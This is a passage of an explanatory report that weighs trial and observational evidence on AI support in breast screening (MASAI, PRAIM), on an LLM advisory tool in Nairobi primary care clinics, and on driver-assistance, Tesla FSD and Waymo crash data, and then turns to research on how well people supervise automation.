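| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. Removing a second reader is very unlikely to have increased detection, so the AI's scores and marks presumably helped radiologists find the extra cancers. The trial does not show how much each contributed, because the AI group always had both.

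MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. This margin was set beforehand and took into account how much reading the AI would save. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI passed, though narrowly.

The trial makes it unlikely that this way of screening leads to 20% more interval cancers. The true figure could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish that there are fewer. There is still no proof that AI protects women better than two radiologists do. But a hospital that cannot find enough radiologists could screen this way and do far less reading, at little risk to the women it screens.

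The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't provide that proof, because most of it comes from additional cancers that would probably not have appeared within two years. Screening researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 versus 93, based on the rates in the table). If it had found the same 262 cancers at screening as the other group, and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 76%.

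Some of those 76 cancers would have been caught at the next round of screening, at a more dangerous stage. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused the woman any trouble. Fifty-three were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, and about half of those were of the most aggressive grade. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, an expert panel took the small invasive tumours as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That may be right, but a harmless, slow-growing tumour is also likely to be small and confined to the breast when found. The next screening round would be a better test. If the AI group then has fewer cancers than the other group, the software was finding them early.

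Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit, most of them with years of experience, read all the images, which came from one make of machine. A unit with less experienced staff might not do as well with a single reader.

### Germany and other screening programmes

The German PRAIM study was four times larger and took place in much more varied conditions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists used machines from five manufacturers. Staff from Vara, which made the software, helped to run the study. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed the suspicious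 area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same number of women. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of the 2,233 cases where the safety net appeared, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the mammograms the software had labelled normal.

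However, radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI, rather than having them assigned at random, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read those labelled normal with the AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. That left more of the cancers in the group read without AI. The researchers therefore had to change their planned analysis and give most weight to the kinds of mammogram that radiologists read sometimes with AI and sometimes without.

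PRAIM's result depends heavily on this correction. Before it, the detection rates were closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0, and radiologists using AI called back more women (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). After it, they called back slightly fewer. The correction held up when the researchers tested it in several ways, but this dependence makes the result weaker evidence than MASAI's. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

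Other programmes have had similar results. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false alarms fell from 2.4% to 1.6% of women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in America, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 in the AI-STREAM study. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, combines that study with MASAI and another Swedish trial, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. It estimates that AI finds 13% more cancers, but the estimate is so uncertain that AI might actually find fewer. The reviewers advise against using the combined figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

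The breast cancer screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI routinely, as do some clinics in Hungary and the United States, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026. The paper warns that the benefit depends on which tool a clinic uses and where in the process it uses it, and the old software is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

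### An LLM in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and works without a doctor in the room. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each part of the officer's notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, as it is completed during the visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

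NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended that she check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the child would have just gone home without the alert.

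*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians then read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, a large effect for a tool that costs a few cents per patient.

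The result calls for caution because OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the physicians, who often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error at all. More importantly, the physicians judged the notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The biggest improvement was a 32% fall in history-taking errors, the kind that fuller notes would reduce most even if the care were the same.

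Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those whose clinician had AI Consult, 3.8% said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

Clinicians also needed persuading to use the advice. In the first month, they left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, nearly as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings. After Penda coached them individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers, the share fell to 20%. Treatment errors did not clearly fall until the coaching began.

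### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a mostly different group of researchers began a trial to find out whether patients did better when clinical officers had AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Research assistants telephoned the patients after three days and again after 14, without knowing whether each patient's officer had AI Consult. Kenyan family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to hospital, a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription and death.

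Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23% fewer failures with AI after adjustment, with an interval from 45% fewer to 8% more. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though it makes a large harm unlikely.

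NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This seems to contradict the raw counts, in which the AI group had eight more failures than the other group. Those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 1.08.

Differences between the clinics probably explain much of this. The researchers randomised officers, who were not spread evenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where AI patients were concentrated, perhaps because sicker people go there, the AI group will look worse even if the AI does no harm.

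An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 48 of 1,600 fail (3%) | 16 of 400 fail (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 16 of 1,600 fail (1%) |
| Both clinics | 51 of 2,000 fail (2.6%) | 32 of 2,000 fail (1.6%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the totals because most of the patients treated with its help were at the clinic with sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results. The Kenyan researchers also adjusted for differences between individual officers, so that a few officers with unusually many failures could not determine the overall result.

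The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, and it was the trial's main analysis, so nobody chose it for its favourable result. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the statistical method pulls each small clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The overall estimate also deserves less confidence because it changed direction with adjustment.

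### How clinicians answered 1,000 red alerts

The trial's family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the officers' response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. At least 634 of the unjustified responses must have been to sound advice, because only 82 alerts gave unsound advice. Under-reliance was a much bigger problem than over-reliance for the trial's officers, as it was for the kidney specialists who turned down GPT-5.

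Some of the clinicians may have had good reasons they did not write down. A patient might refuse a test or be unable to pay for it, and a physician reading the record later would not know. Even so, 716 is very high. Penda's earlier coaching had roughly halved the share of warnings that clinicians left unresolved. But the trial added no incentives to follow the advice, because its designers wanted to see what happens in routine care.

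Partial use may also explain why physicians who reviewed 2,000 records rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans clearly higher, while the researchers' checks of particular actions mostly found no improvement. Officers with AI were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, and they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked for it, against 5.5% in the other group. In the Nigerian study, too, reviewers who read the records saw an improvement, but the doctors who had examined the patients did not. The AI group's patients did spend about 15 cents less on antibiotics, more than the LLM's cost of 4 cents per patient.

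Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the trial to the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm.

### Why better decisions may not show up as better health

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. In the trial, only 2% of patients treated without AI met the definition of failure, so better care could prevent very few bad outcomes. A 14-day study would also miss later benefits, such as the strokes prevented years afterwards by treating high blood pressure. The baby with the heart defect would probably have recovered from his cold in that time and been counted as a success.

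Patients' own reports can even make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, even if it is inappropriate.

The comparison group may also have performed better than usual. Officers with and without AI shared clinics and could learn from each other. Many had probably taken part in the earlier study, and some in the group without AI may have been using it in the weeks before the trial. Clinicians in that study triggered fewer red alerts over time, which suggests they had learned from the tool. If they kept applying what they had learned, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

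Larger trials could settle some of this. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares with a bad outcome in the two groups. If researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients, they need more people, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for 50% more.

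The researchers designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. By the same calculation, that is enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1.75%. The researchers estimate that a trial of hospitalisations and deaths would also need more than 100,000 people.

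Interval cancers are rarer still, so if AI reduces them from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to show it. A national screening programme could plausibly include that many, since PRAIM gathered data on more than 460,000 women at 12 sites in 20 months. It would take longer to learn whether fewer women die of breast cancer, because many live for years after diagnosis.

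In primary care, the difficulty is different because a model can become outdated before a large trial ends. At the rate the Nairobi trial enrolled patients, enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years. GPT-4o was not OpenAI's strongest model even when the Nairobi trial began, and by the end of such a long trial, the clinics would have little reason to keep using the model it tested.

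## Whether assistance systems have reduced crashes

Medical researchers can assign patients or clinicians to AI at random. Crash researchers have to work from police reports and carmakers' records, because nobody assigns cars with automatic braking to drivers at random. These records cover millions of vehicles, but cars with assistance systems are newer than other cars and their owners may drive differently, so a simple comparison can mislead.

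### Estimating the crashes that a system prevents

Police reports don't record how far each car has travelled, so researchers can't use them alone to calculate crashes per mile. Instead, they often use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares crashes that a system should prevent with other crashes that it cannot affect. They use the number of crashes that the system cannot affect to estimate how much the cars were driven in traffic.

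Emergency braking should stop a car from hitting the vehicle ahead. It does nothing to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind, so those crashes serve as the control.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Were hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with emergency braking | 400 | 800 |
| Cars without it | 300 | 300 |

Cars with emergency braking hit more vehicles than the others did, which looks bad. But other drivers also hit them 800 times, against 300, so they were evidently in traffic much more. Cars without the system hit another vehicle once for every time they were hit. At that rate, the cars with it would have hit 800 vehicles. They hit 400, so the estimated reduction is 50%:

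effectiveness = 1 − (400 / 800) / (300 / 300) = 0.5

The estimate assumes that the system does not change how often a car is hit from behind. However, a car that brakes hard by itself might surprise the driver behind. If this made cars with the system 10% more likely to be hit, the control figure would have been 727 without this effect, and the true reduction would be 45%.

Careful drivers may also be more likely to buy safety features. If so, they would hit fewer vehicles even without the features, while other drivers would still hit them about as often as they hit anyone else. Researchers adjust for what police record, such as the driver's age and whether alcohol was involved, but can't adjust for temperament.

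### Warnings, emergency braking and lane keeping

The largest study of this kind is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Nine carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. PARTS matched these vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in a crash. The table gives each system's estimated reduction in the crashes it is meant to prevent.

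| System | Crashes it should prevent | All | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 8% | 10% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | 2% (not significant) | 5% (not significant) | Not significant |
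| Warning plus steering help | Leaving the road | 5% | 9% | Not significant |
| Warning, steering help and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4% | 11% | 12% |

The result for emergency braking is impressive, and the sample is so large that chance is an implausible explanation. The crash reduction also seems to be growing, from 45.5% in cars from model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in those from 2021–2023.

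The figure for the newest cars depends on an assumption about how much safer they would have been without emergency braking. By 2020, so many new cars had the system that PARTS had few without it to compare. New cars also tend to crash less for other reasons, so PARTS measured how crash risk had fallen from one model year to the next among cars without emergency braking, assumed that the trend continued after 2019, and subtracted it. If other improvements sped up after 2019, the figure overstates the benefit of emergency braking.

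Emergency braking reduced the worst crashes somewhat less than milder ones, perhaps because many of the worst involve very high speeds or drunk drivers. It was also less effective in bad weather, in the dark and on full-size pickups. PARTS could not separate crashes that the brakes prevented from crashes that they made milder. If a car slows from 40 mph to 15 before it hits something, the crash may not appear in the injury figures even though it still happened.

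The 49% figure is for the warning and emergency braking together, because every car with emergency braking also had the warning. Too few of the newer cars had only the warning to estimate its effect separately. Some drivers presumably heard the warning and braked before the car did.

Lane systems allow a more direct comparison between warning drivers and acting for them. Warnings alone had no detectable effect, while cars that also steered back towards the lane left the road about 5% less often. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't prove that steering help is better. But *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for the IIHS, reports that most other studies of both kinds of system also found more benefit from steering.

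These numbers may understate how much both lane systems help drivers who use them. PARTS knew what equipment each car left the factory with, but not whether it was on. Cicchino cites a finding that only about half of drivers keep lane departure prevention switched on. If half the drivers in the PARTS study had it off, an average reduction of 5% would mean a reduction of about 10% for those who had it on. The control, being hit from behind, is also weaker here than for braking. Cars tend to run off the road on fast rural stretches, while rear-end collisions are more common in traffic, so being hit from behind is a poor measure of how much someone drives where a lane system would help.

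Pedestrian braking has a small but statistically clear benefit, plausibly between about 4% and 13%. The benefit may be small partly because a person can step into the road with much less warning than a queue of cars gives.

### Where cars with these systems still crash

In August 2026, PARTS used the same vehicles to look for conditions in which the systems might work less well. For each condition, it compared the share of crashed cars that had the relevant system with the average share. Cars with emergency braking were over-represented among those that hit another vehicle when the driver was older, the road was curved, or there was ice or snow. Cars with pedestrian braking were over-represented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. Cars with the full set of lane systems were over-represented in road departures when the driver was 65 or older, and in those on roads with three lanes or with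 five or more.

The over-representation of cars with emergency braking in certain crashes does not measure how well the system works in them. Cars with emergency braking made up 21% of all cars that hit the vehicle ahead, and 31.5% of those driven by people aged 75 or older. Part of the difference arises because older drivers are more likely to own cars with the system. Among cars hit from behind, 38% had emergency braking overall, compared with 44.5% of those driven by people aged 75 or older.

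Emergency braking still seems to help these drivers, because cars with it made up 31.5% of those that hit something but 44.5% of those that were hit. An earlier PARTS estimate of effectiveness put the reduction in crashes at 35% for drivers aged 75 and over and 52% for those under 25. Emergency braking is therefore probably less useful to older drivers, though the over-representation figures alone don't show by how much.

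In the same comparison, cars with emergency braking made up 20.6% of the cars that hit another vehicle on dry roads and 38.2% of those that were hit. On ice and frost, the shares were 30.5% and 36.0%. This much smaller gap is what one would expect if the software brakes in time but the tyres can't grip. However, the shares don't account for differences between states, and snowy states may have a different mix of cars.

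The finding about teenagers is harder to interpret because there is no control for pedestrian age. The comparison crashes, in which a car is hit from behind, don't involve pedestrians. PARTS doesn't know the reason for the finding, but suggests that teenagers may behave in riskier ways that give the sensors less time.

### Partial automation in Nissans and BMWs

In the PARTS results, lane centring added little benefit beyond that of simpler steering help, so it is unclear whether Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed continuously, prevent crashes that emergency braking and lane departure prevention would not. In theory they could, because a car that keeps its distance and stays in the middle of its lane should get into fewer emergencies.

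The Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation, first looked for a benefit in insurance claims. IIHS (2024) reports that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking than for those without. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, did not lower claims further. BMW's system also made no significant difference beyond the features it came with. But most insurance claims come from minor collisions on roads where drivers rarely use these systems, so the analysis could have missed a benefit on fast roads.

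Cicchino therefore examined police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures, first on interstates and other fast roads without junctions. Odometer readings gave the distance driven, so this study didn't need quasi-induced exposure.

In an initial comparison on fast roads, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with only collision warning and emergency braking, and 25% fewer lane departures than Rogues with only the lane safety features. Both results were borderline statistically significant.

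Cicchino then made the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use ProPILOT Assist there, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, its advantage should have largely disappeared, but on these roads Rogues with ProPILOT Assist still had 43% fewer rear-end crashes and 31% fewer lane departures. Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible.

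Better headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and their advantage in lane departures on fast roads was greatest in the dark. Headlights are a less convincing explanation for the difference in rear-end crashes, since a driver can see the tail lights of the car ahead. People who paid extra for the system may also have already been safer drivers.

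Another possible explanation favours the system. Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on fast roads. If buyers of ProPILOT Assist did unusually little of their driving in town, they would have fewer slow-road crashes per mile of total driving, even if they were no safer there. Their larger share of fast-road driving would also make the system's benefit on those roads look smaller than it was. The slow-road comparison is a good reason to distrust the apparent gain, but it doesn't show that the gain was zero.

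The BMWs showed no significant difference in lane departures on either kind of road. Cicchino compared only lane departures for these cars because the ones with the Level 2 system also had better emergency braking, which would have made the two effects impossible to separate.

Cicchino found "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, compared it to "power windows or heated seats". That comparison somewhat understates the risk, because partial automation can tempt drivers to stop watching the road.

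Even an excellent Level 2 system for highways could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstates. If drivers used the system for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of police-reported crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

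These Nissan and BMW systems were early designs, and both companies have since replaced them. Cicchino also cites a study that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without General Motors' more advanced Super Cruise. But in another study, owners of 28% of the cars with Super Cruise never used it, and the rest had it on for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available. A comparison of cars with and without the system could easily miss a benefit that occurs only while it is on. Measuring such a benefit requires records of when drivers use the system, which carmakers have but outside researchers usually don't.

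### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has published figures based on such records. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, changes lanes and handles junctions, both in town and on highways. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles.

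Tesla's executives have used such figures to claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. The company lowered the claim to seven times after it stopped including miles driven with Autopilot, its older highway system. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the result misleading marketing.

The biggest problem they found was that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. It counted its own crashes in which airbags deployed, but for the national average it used crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so the average driver looked much worse. Tesla says the tow-away database is the closest federal match in severity, since the broader police data consist mostly of crashes with no injuries. But the tow-away database also records whether airbags deployed. When a former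 government statistician compared only airbag crashes for Reuters, Tesla's original tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. The same proportional reduction would lower the newer sevenfold figure to a little over twofold.

Even that comparison is too generous to Tesla, because the average Tesla is about four years old and the average American vehicle is nearly 13. PARTS found that emergency braking alone halves rear-end collisions, and many older cars don't have it. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters.

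Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at the time or had switched off within the previous five seconds. American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a system disengages. If a driver takes over because the car has chosen a bad path and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

A better comparison appears in Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company compiled to seek approval for FSD in Europe. It compares Teslas using FSD with manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking and other safety features, separately for each type of road, which avoids most of the problems with the national average. In 2025, cars using FSD in North America had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, a difference too large to ignore. The reduction on highways was 44.7%, according to EVwire.

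The comparison still doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, as Tesla acknowledges, and drivers decide when to use FSD. A hypothetical example shows how much that could matter. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and that one type of road has one major collision per million miles in easy conditions and four in hard ones. People who drive themselves do half their miles in each, so they have 2.5 collisions per million miles. If 90% of FSD miles are in easy conditions, the rate with FSD will be 1.3, which is 48% lower only because of when drivers use it.

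Nobody outside Tesla knows whether drivers are that selective. They would have to be even more selective to produce the 69% reduction that Tesla found on arterial roads, so some of the benefit may well be real. The cars in the two groups may also differ, because Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with one generation of its computer, Hardware 4, but apparently didn't limit the manual group in the same way.

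Tesla's tests in Europe are weak evidence that FSD reduces crashes. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles there with no collisions that the company blamed on FSD. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* quotes Tesla's estimate that the average American driver has one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles on other roads. On the engineers' mix of roads, that driver would have about one major collision in 793,000 miles, and about a one-in-three chance of having none.

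All these figures describe FSD and its driver together. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had watched clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised a pedestrian at a crossing. When the driver prevents a crash like that, FSD's record improves. The figures therefore don't measure how safe the car would be with nobody watching.

The dispute has reached regulators and politicians. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had used its published statistics to seek approval from officials in Sweden and the Netherlands. The next day, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. In the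 letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they also pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be missing from its data.

The senators want companies to disclose miles driven, road types and the methods behind any public safety claim. This request is sensible because NHTSA collects crash reports but not the distance cars travel with a system on, so no one outside the companies can calculate a crash rate.

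### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's taxis have no one at the wheel to prevent a crash or choose when to switch the system on. In September 2026 Waymo published results for 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that the taxis had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

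In its previous update, Waymo (2026) explained that it compares its taxis with human drivers in the same areas over the same period. The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault. Reuters adds that Waymo adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood its taxis use, compares crashes of similar severity, and publishes in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers. According to Waymo, one such paper, covering the first 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Over nearly five times that distance, the reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians is now 93%.

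These are Waymo's figures about its own product. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results don't show how the software would perform on a rural road in a snowstorm. Waymo also groups deaths with serious injuries, and fatal crashes alone are probably still too rare for a reliable comparison.

Some of the criticism of Tesla also applies to Waymo, whose comparison includes human drivers who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without emergency braking. An attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But the age of the cars can't explain most of the difference, because pedestrian braking reduced injury crashes by only 8.5% in the PARTS study, far less than Waymo's 93% reduction.

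### Which view the crash data support

Emergency braking has the best evidence of any system that assists a driver. It fits the third view, role separation, better than the first because, like Toyota's Guardian, it leaves the driving to the person. Systems that only inform the driver would better support the first view, but lane departure warning had no clear effect by itself, and PARTS couldn't measure collision warning separately.

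Partial automation is the most ambitious arrangement for cars under the first view, but the Nissan and BMW results give no good reason to think it prevents crashes. Tesla's comparison within its own fleet may indicate that newer systems do better. To find out, independent researchers would need Tesla's records of when and where drivers used FSD, including any use in the minute before each crash.

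Waymo's results support the view that the machine should act alone once it is better than a person, at least in the cities where its taxis operate. This is stronger evidence than Emanuel and his co-authors have for medicine, because it is based on injuries to real people rather than scores on written cases. Waymo's results do not show that Tesla could safely remove its drivers, since nobody has published how many crashes those drivers prevent.

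## Whether drivers can supervise a car that drives itself

Tesla's supervised cars, which are Level 2, depend on drivers to notice what the software misses. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could watch a screen before starting to miss submarines.

### Why attention lapses when little goes wrong

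Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, had people watch a pointer that jumped forward once a second on a blank clock face and press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. He reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour of a two-hour session. People did much better when an experimenter told them each time whether they had caught the jump. Drivers seldom get that kind of feedback, and one who looks down for four seconds and then sees a clear road learns only that it was safe to look down.

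Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. This leaves the operators with monitoring, which people do badly, and with the situations the engineers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

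Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had nothing else to do, drivers have phones, passengers and a navigation screen, and these distractions seem to matter more than boredom. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. They caught only about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the failures.

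In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey generalize from results like these. They argue that people direct their limited attention where it seems needed, so they shift it from a machine that behaves consistently to tasks they must do themselves. Each time they neglect the machine and nothing goes wrong, they have more reason to neglect it again. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not prevent it.

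Drivers who watch the automation only some of the time may be using their attention sensibly. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers had to work out how often people ought to look before calling them complacent, because even someone who checks at the ideal rate will sometimes miss a failure. His objection is fair, but a driver who divides attention sensibly on average can still hit a stationary car.

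A better system can also make the car and driver less safe together. The crash rate is the rate at which the system fails to handle a hazard, multiplied by the share of those failures that the driver misses. Suppose a system fails once every 10,000 miles and its driver misses one failure in 100. They will crash once every million miles on average. An improved version fails half as often, but if drivers trust it more and miss three failures in 100, they will crash about once every 670,000 miles.

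### What drivers do while the car steers

Drivers pay less attention when the car steers. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) filmed volunteers who borrowed cars for a month. With lane centring on, those who had a Volvo were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. In several other on-road studies that the NTSB reviews, drivers using Level 2 automation looked away for longer and used phones and screens more than when they drove manually.

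A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, which the NTSB also cites, is closer to the invented example above. It compared earlier and later systems from the same carmaker. The later systems could steer for longer without interruption, and drivers using them spent considerably more time on other activities.

Drivers may also misunderstand what their cars can do. In a survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across the makes. Owners of all three makes said that they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on than without it, and that doing so was safer.

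Another study in the NTSB's review found that people disengage more in situations they consider less risky. If they look away only on straight, empty roads, longer glances need not cause many more crashes. But a quiet road is where a driver least expects a stopped car, and people are bad at seeing what they don't expect. In laboratory tests with brief clips of road scenes, people could reliably spot obvious hazards in less than half a second when half the clips contained one. When only 1% of the clips did, they missed 57% of the hazards.

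How long drivers look away from the road affects how well they respond to hazards. Horrey and Wickens (2007) had people drive a simulator manually while using an in-car display. Occasionally, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just as the driver looked up. After glances at the display of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and sometimes crashed.

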